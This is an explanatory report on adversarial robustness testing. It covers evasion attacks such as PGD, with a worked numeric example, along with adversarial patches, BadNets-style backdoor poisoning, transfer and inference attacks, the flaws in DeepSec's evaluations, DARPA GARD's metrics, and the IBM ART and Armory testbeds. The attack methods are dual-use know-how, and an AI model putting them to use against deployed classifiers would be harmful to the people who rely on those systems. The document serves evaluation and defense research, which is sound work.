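# DARPA's GARD program, NIST's Dioptra and government testbeds for adversarial robustness

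## How attacks on machine-learning models are tested, and what was wrong with the tests by 2019

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. An image classifier may label ordinary photographs correctly almost every time and still fail when someone alters a photograph to deceive it. From 2019 the United States government paid for software that measures this weakness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which sought defenses that work against many kinds of attack, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a testbed called Dioptra. By 2019, published robustness scores had a poor record because researchers kept breaking defenses that had passed their inventors' own tests.

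*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current vocabulary for the field. NIST withdrew an earlier draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), in March 2023, so it is of historical interest only.

### Adversarial examples, patches and poisoned data

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, gives the usual example, in which visual changes to a stop sign led a model to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would easily have recognized it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which researchers stuck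 black and white stickers on road signs. The experiment targeted a sign classifier, not a complete vehicle.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) writes the attacker's image as x′ = x + δ, where x is a legitimate image and δ is a perturbation that makes the model give x and x′ different labels. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap in another photograph. Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ. The maximum size allowed is the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

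An adversarial patch has a different limit. The attacker may change one area of a scene completely, using a visible pattern that is printed or rendered, but must leave the rest alone. Researchers used a similar method, eyeglass frames with a printed pattern, to make a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, are harder to fool than classifiers because the attack has to work on many candidate boxes of different sizes. A printed pattern also has to keep working as distance, angle, light and camera change, so attackers optimize it over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation.

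All of these are evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model's performance overall, while others plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. In BadNets, the 2017 experiment that introduced the idea, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. An adversarial patch can look much the same, but its designer doesn't need access to the training data.

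### What the attacker knows

A robustness test means little without a threat model, a statement of what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. The attacker's knowledge affects the result more than the goal does. White-box attackers know the full model, including any defense built into it. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the cases in between.

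Black-box attackers can still attack a model effectively. If the system returns a probability for each label, they can change the input slightly and use the resulting shifts in probability to estimate which changes the model is most vulnerable to. If it returns only the label, they can search along the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it and sends them to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

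White-box attacks assume more knowledge of the model than most real attackers have. Testers use them to find the worst case, since a defense that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail as soon as someone learns how it works. But these attacks are a poor guide to what ordinary criminals do. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization.

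### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard white-box evasion attack. It turns the usual method of training a model around. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce a loss, J(x, y), a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's problem as:

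maximize J(x′, y) over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For a deep network this is usually intractable, so attacks look for an approximate answer. With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ]

The starting point x₀ is the original image or a random point within the budget. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the step size α, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to exactly ε away. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the process. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step.

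The word "descent" in PGD causes some confusion, because the update above increases the loss. Vassilev and colleagues describe PGD as minimizing the loss, which fits a targeted attack, where the attacker lowers the loss for the label they want. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the true label.

A toy classifier with two pixels illustrates the arithmetic. The pixels' brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1, and the model computes a score z = 4x₁ − 5x₂ − 0.2. A positive score means "stop sign", the probability of that label is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the loss is −ln p. The original image is (0.60, 0.30), the budget ε is 0.10 and the step size α is 0.06. The starting gradient of the loss is about (−1.33, +1.66), so the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

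| Stage | Pixels | Score z | Probability of "stop sign" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| After step 1 | (0.54, 0.36) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.48, 0.42) | −0.38 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.50, 0.40) | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The second step moves each pixel 0.12 from its original value, and the projection reduces that change to 0.10. The score is still negative, so the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. A tester who stopped after one step would have recorded a correct answer.

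### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Testers summarize such runs as accuracy under attack. They run an attack A on each of the N images in a test set and count how often the classifier C still gives the right label:

accuracy under attack = (1/N) · Σ 1[ C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. On unattacked inputs, the same formula gives the model's benign performance.

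Strictly defined, robustness is the share of images for which no permitted change produces an error. Accuracy under attack is a weaker measure because it counts every failed attack as a success for the model, whether no harmful change was possible within the permitted limits or the attack missed one. It can therefore overstate robustness but cannot understate it. For example, a model might label 60 out of 100 images correctly under ten steps of PGD, 35 under a longer run, and 10 under a better attack. Each figure would be accurate for the attack used, but the true robustness could still be zero.

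Certified defenses prove, for some inputs, that no change within a stated budget can alter the label, which gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Randomized smoothing does this by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common label. Vassilev and colleagues note that certified defenses reduce accuracy and require more computation. The proofs also cover only part of a test set, so most evaluations have had to rely on attacks.

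Dong and colleagues ran 15 attack methods against 16 models and found that the ranking of two defenses under the same attack could depend on the perturbation budget or the number of iterations. They therefore plotted accuracy against each quantity, whereas earlier papers had usually reported a single point. In their tests, the most robust models came from adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. This training lowered accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the model trained against PGD scored 87.3%, compared with 92.6% for an ordinary network.

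### Defenses that passed weak tests

Many defenses of the 2010s scored well because they obstructed the attack algorithm without correcting the model's errors. Some compressed each image as a JPEG or rounded its pixel values before classification. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no usable gradient and barely changes the image. Images that fool the model still exist within the budget, but PGD can't find them.

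Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this effect "obfuscated gradients" in a paper that won the best-paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (Carlini, 2018, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*). To get around it, they ran the defense unchanged when classifying the image but replaced the obstructing part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defense relied on randomness, an attacker could average the gradient over many random draws. These are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defense they target.

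Researchers broke many published defenses. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and the attacks in the obfuscated-gradients paper defeated several more defenses. Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented another 13 after 2019. These counts do not give a failure rate for defenses in general, since the attackers chose their targets, but they do show that a good score in a defense's original paper was weak evidence that it worked. DARPA made the same complaint when it announced GARD, saying that existing defenses protected against specific, predefined attacks and remained open to others.

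Part of the problem was that inventors tested their own defenses. A proper evaluation requires them to try hard to break the defense, which takes time and, if they succeed, leaves them with nothing to publish. A common platform that ran every attack against every defense seemed like a solution.

### The DeepSec dispute

Xiang Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for analyzing the security of deep learning models, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defenses. Carlini (2019) criticized DeepSec's results in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, a poster at the same conference.

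Carlini's most serious charge was that DeepSec made its adversarial examples against undefended models and then replayed them on the defended ones. DeepSec described the results as white-box, but a white-box attack has to run against the defended model itself. The experiments measured only how well attacks transferred from one model to another, with no queries to the target and no adaptation to the defense. Carlini granted that transfer might be of some interest, but it could not support the paper's conclusion that all the defenses were "more or less" effective, when most of them offered no robustness against the best attacks then known.

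He also found that the attacks themselves were too weak. The table sets DeepSec's success rates beside the figures that Carlini gives for comparison.

| Attack | DeepSec's success rate | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, run on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels strongly) | 76% | 95% | The official code in CleverHans, an open-source attack library |
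| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The FGSM row is the strongest evidence, because both programs attacked the same model. Comparisons with earlier papers are less reliable, since the models may differ. Chance does not explain the FGSM gap. Carlini ran DeepSec's own FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. This variation also undermined many of DeepSec's comparisons between attacks, because the paper reported no error bars.

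DeepSec's version of adversarial training was also flawed. It mixed clean images into the training, used too small a model and stopped after 20 passes through the data, where the original method needed 83. The platform then ranked a cruder form of adversarial training above this one, contrary to earlier results.

The developers also summarized their results in misleading ways. They rated each defense by its average score over many attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. The average also ran across threat models, so a reported robustness of 60% meant that an adversary who picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 in 45% of cases and ℓ0 in 5%), and then an attack at random, would fail 60% of the time. Success rates were also measured on different numbers of images. One attack on a defense succeeded on 39% of only 134 images, all of which had already fooled the undefended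 model, while another attack on the same defense succeeded on 16.3% of a full 1,000. The attack with the lower rate had therefore fooled the defended model more often, about 163 times against 52.

Some budgets were too large to be meaningful. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform gray, and DeepSec's experiments went up to 0.6. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A properly working attack cannot do worse with a larger budget, because every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. Checking for such reversals takes almost no effort and would have exposed the fault before publication.

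Carlini examined four attacks and one defense out of the 29 methods on the DeepSec platform and found a significant flaw in each. He did not show that the other 24 were wrong, but he advised against using DeepSec to evaluate defenses until someone had confirmed that they were correct.

In Carlini's 2019 GitHub thread, the DeepSec team replied that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. The team added that users who wanted to attack a defended model directly could do so in most cases by swapping one model file for another. The point about proof is correct, and is another instance of the upper-bound problem. But it does little to justify the published results, because by the team's account the platform could already run most of the direct attacks that the paper had left out. Software can run known attacks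 the same way each time, but someone still has to work out the attack that a new defense calls for. This limits every shared testbed, including the ones the government was about to fund.

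## The design of DARPA's GARD program, 2019

DARPA invited research teams to apply to the program in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), solicitation number HR001119S0026. It published the solicitation on February 12 and set an April 11 deadline for full proposals. The agency was pessimistic about the field because new attacks needed less and less knowledge of their targets, each new defense prompted an attack that got past it, and some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks would always be open to attack.

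Adversarial training looked promising to DARPA because it was meant to work against any attack within a chosen perturbation budget, whatever algorithm the attacker used. But the training was slow, and it protected a model only under the norm chosen in advance. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker completely changes a few pixels. DARPA therefore asked for defenses that cover classes of threat and excluded research that addressed only particular attacks.

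DARPA wanted the program to produce a theory of what makes a model vulnerable or defensible, general defense algorithms with a principled basis, and tests that would show which defense works best in a given situation with the resources available. The tests would be scenarios, each with its own threat model and limits on attacker and defender. DARPA thought that existing evaluations often relied on simplistic measures with little bearing on security.

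The scenarios had to cover a wide range of conditions, including evasion and poisoning, and attackers with white-box, black-box or no access to the model. DARPA called attacks without access "blind" attacks, meaning transfer attacks. It thought they were important because hiding the model does not stop them. It gave similar weight to physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, because a defense that protects only the digital image does not stop changes to the scene itself. Teams also had to measure the computing time and resources their algorithms used, since many published attacks assumed an attacker without such limits. They could borrow ideas from the immune system or animal perception, but DARPA would judge the results only by how well they protected a model.

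### Three phases over 48 months

DARPA divided the four years into three phases and planned to make the tests harder in each.

| Phase | Months | Sensors | What DARPA planned to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | A single camera or sound source | Tests of classification, object detection and localization, under evasion or poisoning attacks |
| 2 | 13–30 | Several cameras or sound sources | Prediction tasks, black-box attacks, combinations of attacks, backdoors |
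| 3 | 31–48 | Different kinds of sensor together, such as video and audio | White-box attacks, and defenses that adapt or gather more data during an attack |

Every team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. For images, DARPA asked for datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, because much of the earlier work had used datasets too simple to test a large system. The first audio tests were to include identifying a speaker from a group of 20 who shared a language and an accent. Speech recognition with a limited vocabulary would come later. Video teams had to identify and locate objects, and DARPA encouraged them to combine information from successive frames. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world, with the rest run on digital inputs or in simulation.

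A defense could meet a goal in the program's first phase without facing an attacker who knew how it worked. DARPA listed such white-box attacks as an increase in the attacker's capability for the third phase, although they are the usual way to look for the worst case. Elsewhere in the solicitation, DARPA promised to test a range of attacker knowledge but didn't tie this to a phase, so the plan did not rule out earlier white-box tests.

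### Separate teams for the defenses and the testbed

DARPA expected to fund several teams for theory and defenses and one team for the testbed. An organization could submit separate proposals for both, but if DARPA selected it for theory or defenses, it could not do any of the testbed work. DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the test results objective. A company that built both might choose attacks that its own defense handled well, even without meaning to. Published defenses had a poor record partly because their inventors had tested them, and the rule addressed that problem.

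The testbed team had to implement published attacks, add new ones as they appeared, and adapt them to the evaluation scenarios. It also supplied the baseline defenses against which DARPA would compare the new defenses that other teams built. A separate Government Evaluator devised the scenarios and ran the evaluations, using the testbed and adding to it where necessary.

DARPA did not recruit the evaluator through the solicitation. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, generated the datasets and scenarios for Armory, the testbed the program produced. The evaluator's job included devising scenarios, so MITRE probably filled at least part of that role.

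The separation was only partial, because defense teams could join the discussion of scenarios and DARPA promised them ample notice before each evaluation. This was sensible, since a team cannot design a defense without knowing the threat, but it means the scores measure how a defense performs against a threat its designers expected.

Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research created the testbed and the other public tools, according to DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*. Two Six Technologies is a contractor that works mainly for defense and intelligence agencies. One of the teams working on defenses paired Intel, the prime contractor, with the Georgia Institute of Technology. Intel described the project as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. In the first phase the two worked on object detection, using "spatial, temporal and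 semantic coherence" in still images and video, which roughly means checking whether the parts of a scene fit together and stay consistent from one frame to the next.

The University of Maryland received $3.1 million for another four-year project, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from its Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist there, led a team that included Jonathan Katz of George Mason University. They planned to improve defenses against evasion and poisoning, to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed, and to develop the theory behind both. Goldstein also wanted to study systems whose security, as far as he knew, nobody had examined, such as copyright detectors and stock-trading bots.

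Hava Siegelmann was the program manager when DARPA issued the solicitation. Bruce Draper had taken over by December 2021, when ExecutiveGov quoted him as program manager. A May 2022 page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists him as project lead.

### How DARPA defined DFOM and DIBD

DARPA chose two main measures of success. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a defense recovers. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with what a standard defense achieves. Both use four accuracy scores, which DARPA set out in a diagram and labeled with letters in its formulas. The formulas, and DARPA's comments on them, imply these meanings:

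- N is the accuracy of the undefended model on unattacked inputs, its benign performance.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.
- B is the accuracy under attack with the baseline defense.

The two measures are then:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DARPA's comments support this reading. The agency calls N − P the effectiveness of the attack and M − P the improvement due to the new defense. It also notes that DFOM equals 1 for a perfect defense (M = N) and that a DIBD above 1 means the new defense outperforms the baseline.

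Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly, and an attack reduces this to 10%. A baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new defense raises it to 60%. The attack lowered accuracy by 80 percentage points and the new defense recovered 50 of them, so DFOM is 50/80, or 0.625. The baseline recovered 20 points, so DIBD is 50/20, or 2.5.

DARPA gave "the Madry defense", adversarial training against PGD, as an example of a baseline. The agency expected DFOM to vary with the difficulty of the scenario. It preferred DIBD for comparisons across scenarios, reasoning that a difficult scenario would lower the baseline's performance too.

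DARPA then set goals for each phase.

| Phase | DFOM above, for all inputs | DIBD above, for images | DIBD above, for sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The third-phase goals were very ambitious. Because N comes from the undefended model, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs caused by a defense also lowers its DFOM. Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary one and one trained against PGD. If an attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero and did not harm the other, the DFOM would be 87.3/92.6, or about 0.94, which is still below the final goal of 0.95. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller dataset than the ones DARPA wanted, but the example shows how little clean accuracy a defense could lose and still meet the goal.

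Besides checking whether a defense met the goals, DARPA planned to consider how much access and how many queries an attack needed, which kinds of error the defended model made, and how much time, computation and energy the defense used. A defense that exceeded its goal might still be impractical if it needed too much computing power.

### When the denominators are small

The two measures are closely related. Dividing the top and bottom of DIBD by N − P gives:

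DIBD = DFOM / r, where r = (B − P) / (N − P)

Here r is the baseline's DFOM. A new defense's DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless the defended model is more accurate under attack than the undefended model is without an attack, so in practice DIBD cannot exceed 1/r. If the baseline recovers half of the lost accuracy, even a perfect defense has a DIBD of 2 and misses the final goal for images. To reach 3, a team needs a scenario in which the baseline recovers no more than a third of the loss. A DIBD of 100 requires a baseline that recovers no more than 1%.

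This weakens DARPA's case for using DIBD to compare scenarios, because the highest possible score depends on how well the baseline works in each one. The goals of 100 for sound and video make sense only if adversarial training barely helps with those inputs. If someone improved the baseline, a defense that had met the goal could miss it without becoming worse.

A goal of 100 also pushes the calculation into a range where DIBD is unstable. M − P can never be more than 100 percentage points, so B − P can be at most one point. When the denominator is that small, a slight error in B has a large effect. If the measured value of B is off by a small amount e, DIBD changes by approximately:

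−e · (M − P) / (B − P)²

The square in the denominator makes the effect grow rapidly as B approaches P. In the example above, where N is 90%, P is 10% and M is 60%, DFOM is 0.625 for any baseline, while DIBD changes as follows.

| Baseline accuracy under attack, B | B − P, in percentage points | DIBD |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 12% | 2 | 25 |
| 11% | 1 | 50 |
| 10.5% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | Undefined |
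| 9% | −1 | −50 |

In a test on 1,000 inputs, a difference of five answers can change DIBD from 50 to 100. The standard error of an accuracy near 10% is about one percentage point at that size, so chance alone could move the baseline between several of these rows. The last row is particularly misleading because DIBD turns negative even though the new defense is as good as before and the baseline now lowers accuracy.

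DFOM has the same problem when the attack is weak and P is close to N, so it is meaningful only when the attack greatly reduces the undefended model's accuracy. An error of e in M changes DFOM by e/(N − P), and an error of e in P changes it by about −e · (N − M)/(N − P)². If an attack reduces accuracy only from 90% to 88%, a defense that scores 87% has a DFOM of −0.5, while one that scores 90% has a perfect 1.0. On a test of 100 images, those two defenses differ by only three correct answers.

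DARPA knew that both ratios would vary from one random sample of inputs to another, and asked teams to report them as histograms. It also required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the sampled values, but did not explain whether 90% of the samples had to beat the goal or only the best 10%. The difference matters a great deal for DIBD, because a near-zero denominator can produce a few very large values by chance.

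### What a weak attack does to the scores

DARPA explicitly warned about only one measure, an auxiliary one called "net defense effectiveness" and defined as N − M. It described this as the accuracy a defense restores, but the formula gives the accuracy still missing, so lower is better. DARPA warned that a weak attack and a weak defense could be used to game the measure. If an attack reduces accuracy from 90% to 88% and the defense does nothing, the gap is only two points. The useful defense in the earlier example, which raised accuracy from 10% to 60% under a strong attack, leaves a gap of 30 points.

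DFOM correctly gives the useless defense a score of zero, but it does not account for another fault, which Carlini found in DeepSec, where the attack works well on the undefended model and badly on the defended one. Suppose again that accuracy falls from 90% to 10% without a defense. If testers replay the same adversarial examples against a new defense, it might score 82%, for a DFOM of 0.9. An adaptive attack might then reduce it to 26%, for a DFOM of 0.2. With the baseline at 30%, DIBD falls from 3.6, which is above the final goal for images, to 0.8, which is worse than the baseline. Since M is accuracy under whatever attack the testers ran, it is only an upper bound on robustness, so both ratios can overstate how well a defense works.

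A poorly trained baseline, like DeepSec's version of adversarial training, also inflates DIBD. If careless training gives a baseline of 30% and proper training would have given 50%, a new defense at 60% has a DIBD of 2.5 against the first baseline and 1.25 against the second. A DIBD of 2.5 beats the second-phase goal for images, but 1.25 misses even the first-phase goal. DARPA had the testbed team implement the baselines. That team had no defense of its own to promote, but it still had to train the baselines well.

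### Published attacks, civilian data and a testbed for others to use

DARPA limited the program to published attacks, including any that appeared during its four years. Teams could not develop new attacks as part of their research. If too few attacks had been published for a project, DARPA would negotiate changes to the work. This was possible in audio, where, according to DARPA, nobody had yet published a physical attack.

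The restriction to published attacks is hard to reconcile with the need for adaptive attacks, since nobody could have published an attack designed for a defense that did not yet exist. DARPA told the testbed team to adapt published attacks to the scenarios, but its examples were physical-world and black-box attacks. It did not clearly assign anyone to study each new defense and work out how to break it.

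Google Research later made material for training researchers to evaluate defenses. DARPA (2021) describes a collection of "test dummies", defenses that represent common ideas and that researchers already know to be broken. Users practice evaluating them and finding their faults. Draper said he wanted researchers to learn how their ideas really worked and to avoid common mistakes. The exercises could improve a team's judgment, but they could not supply the right attack for a new defense.

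DARPA also excluded attacks on military or other government systems and ruled out extending the work to military datasets. The scenarios would not imitate a particular Pentagon system, and military-specific sensors were not a priority. DARPA described GARD as basic research and expected to place no restrictions on publication. These choices made it easier for universities to take part and for everyone to share code, but they also meant that the program's results would come from civilian data.

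DARPA also excluded work on the theft of private data from models, ordinary cybersecurity, and methods that only detect attacks without otherwise defending the model. It excluded robustness to random noise because an attacker can reliably produce an input that noise would almost never produce.

DARPA wanted the testbed to be "ready for transition" by the third phase, meaning ready to hand to an organization that would use it. The solicitation called for a testbed that other organizations could run. A military office that took over the software would get working attacks and metrics, but it would have to add its own models, data and threat models. It would also have to decide what score was good enough, because DARPA had written its DFOM and DIBD goals to measure research progress, not to set the results a product must reach before a buyer accepts it.

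DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of its fiscal 2020 budget request, places GARD under basic research. It lists $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.244 million for fiscal 2020, when DARPA planned to begin building defenses and the testbed. The 2020 figure was about 8% of the agency's request for its mathematics and computer science project. DARPA argued that such defenses would be essential if the military was to rely on machine learning in contested environments.

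DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested another $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the effort was wrapping up. These figures cover separate years and include requests, so they do not add up to the program's total cost. They do suggest that the schedule slipped, because DARPA had told applicants to assume a start on December 1, 2019, and the 48 months would then have ended in November 2023, the second month of fiscal 2024.

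## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and the Armory testbed, 2018–2024

GARD's testbed has two layers of software. The lower layer is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defenses that IBM started in 2018, before GARD began. Two Six Technologies developed the upper layer, Armory, for GARD. Armory loads a model and a dataset, runs ART's attacks and defenses on them under fixed conditions, and records the results.

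A researcher can use ART without Armory, but then has to choose the data, decide what to measure and write the code that connects everything. Two researchers who make these choices differently may get different scores for the same defense. With Armory, a researcher puts these choices in a configuration file that others can inspect and rerun.

### IBM's library and its four families of attack

ART's early versions dealt mostly with evasion. According to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, that version added a defense against poisoning. The defense records how the neurons in a trained network respond to each training image and groups the images that produce similar responses. Images with a backdoor trigger tend to form their own group, which the user can remove.

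*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists 17 attack modules in the first major release, all for evasion. The release also extended ART beyond neural networks to other kinds of model, such as decision trees, because business data often comes in tables. Version 1.4 followed a year later, in 2020. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes it as the first version to cover four families of attack: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

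In an extraction attack, the attacker steals a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. In an inference attack, the attacker uses a trained model to learn private facts about its training data. ART 1.4 offered three types of inference attack. Membership inference tests whether a person's record was in the training data, which could reveal an illness if the model was trained on patient records. Attribute inference fills in a missing detail of a known record, such as a salary. Model inversion reconstructs a typical training example for each class. IBM demonstrated it on a classifier of handwritten digits and recovered a recognizable image of each digit.

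IBM also used the membership attacks to test two privacy defenses on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. One defense anonymized the training records, and the other added noise during training. With each defense at its stronger setting, the models scored 0.81 and 0.79 on test data, and IBM reported that the defenses made the attacks less successful with little loss of model accuracy. This work was outside GARD because DARPA had excluded the theft of private data from the program.

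IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation in the summer of 2020, hoping other organizations would help develop it. By the release of version 1.4, more than 40 people had contributed code.

### One interface for many kinds of model

Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn each represent models differently, so attack code written for one will not run on another. ART's developers therefore wrote a wrapper for each library that gives every model the same set of functions. Attacks call those functions, so the same attack code works whichever library the model uses. Without wrappers, the 17 attacks in ART 1.0.0 would have needed up to 170 versions to cover the ten libraries it supported.

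| Function | What it does | Where ART uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `predict` | Returns a probability or score for each label | All evasion attacks, including black-box ones |
| `loss_gradient` | Returns how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter | FGSM and PGD |
| `class_gradient` | Returns how fast the score for each label changes | White-box attacks that look for the nearest boundary between labels |
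| `get_activations` | Returns the responses of the neurons in a chosen layer | The poisoning defense from version 0.3.0 |
| `fit` | Trains the model on the data supplied | Adversarial training |

ART's basic wrapper supports black-box attacks, which need only the model's outputs. White-box attacks also need its gradients, which ART handles in a separate class. If a company won't share its model, a tester can wrap a Python function that sends inputs to the company's system and returns the answers. White-box attacks can't run on this wrapper, so a good score is no evidence that the model would withstand an attacker who had a copy of it.

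In each step of PGD, the attack passes the current images and their correct labels to `loss_gradient`. The wrapper gets the gradient from PyTorch or whichever library runs the model and returns it as an array of numbers. The attack then updates the images and clips any pixel values outside the valid range.

The user has to state that range when wrapping the model, and a mistake can invalidate the test. Some programs store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. The common CIFAR-10 budget is 8 on the larger scale and about 0.031 on the smaller one. If the user enters 0.031 for a model that expects values up to 255, the attack changes almost nothing and the model looks robust. Entering 8 for a model that expects values up to 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image.

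Users can also attach defenses to the wrapper, which applies them in order before each prediction. When an attack needs a gradient, the wrapper backpropagates through the defenses as well as the model. For a defense with no usable gradient, such as rounding, ART substitutes an approximation, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did. An ART attack can therefore target the defended model directly, unlike the attacks in DeepSec's published experiments. But a standard approximation may be poor for an unusual defense. PGD would then run without an error message, and the measured accuracy would be too high.

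### What DARPA's money added to ART

DARPA funded part of ART's later development under a contract acknowledged in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In 2021 DARPA said GARD was adding datasets, evaluation methods and "entire processes" to the library, with the aim of making it a definitive standard. Draper, the program manager, told reporters that the program had taken IBM's existing library and "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

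Neither account lists the features that DARPA paid for, but ART's release notes suggest some of them. Safety's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox* records that version 1.8.0 introduced the first wrappers for object trackers, models that follow something through a video. The next release changed the wrapper for GoTurn, a tracker that Armory uses as the baseline model in one of its video scenarios. GARD's needs probably prompted at least some of this work, though ART had other users and sponsors.

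Because the GARD teams shared one library, a bug in ART could affect many tests at once. According to Safety, version 1.15.2 fixed two object-detection wrappers that had been altering the original image in memory. A testbed measures how much an attack changed an image by comparing the result with the original, so altering the original can make that measurement wrong. Any later step that uses the image also starts from the altered version. The same release corrected the wrappers' default setting for the position of an image's color channels.

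### The configuration file for an Armory run

Armory's introductory example tests a CIFAR-10 classifier. After installing the software and copying a folder of examples, the user enters one command:

`armory run official_scenario_configs/cifar10_baseline.json`

The command points to a configuration file in JSON, a text format for named settings. The file identifies the scenario, dataset, model, attack and any defense. For most of these it gives a Python module, a function or class in that module, and the arguments to pass. To try another attack, the user edits only the attack entry.

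Other entries control measurement and hardware. For a CIFAR-10 run on one graphics processor, they might look like this:

```json
"metric": {
    "task": "categorical_accuracy",
    "perturbation": "linf",
    "means": true,
    "record_metric_per_sample": true,
    "profiler_type": "basic"
},
"sysconfig": {
    "use_gpu": true,
    "gpus": "0"
}
```

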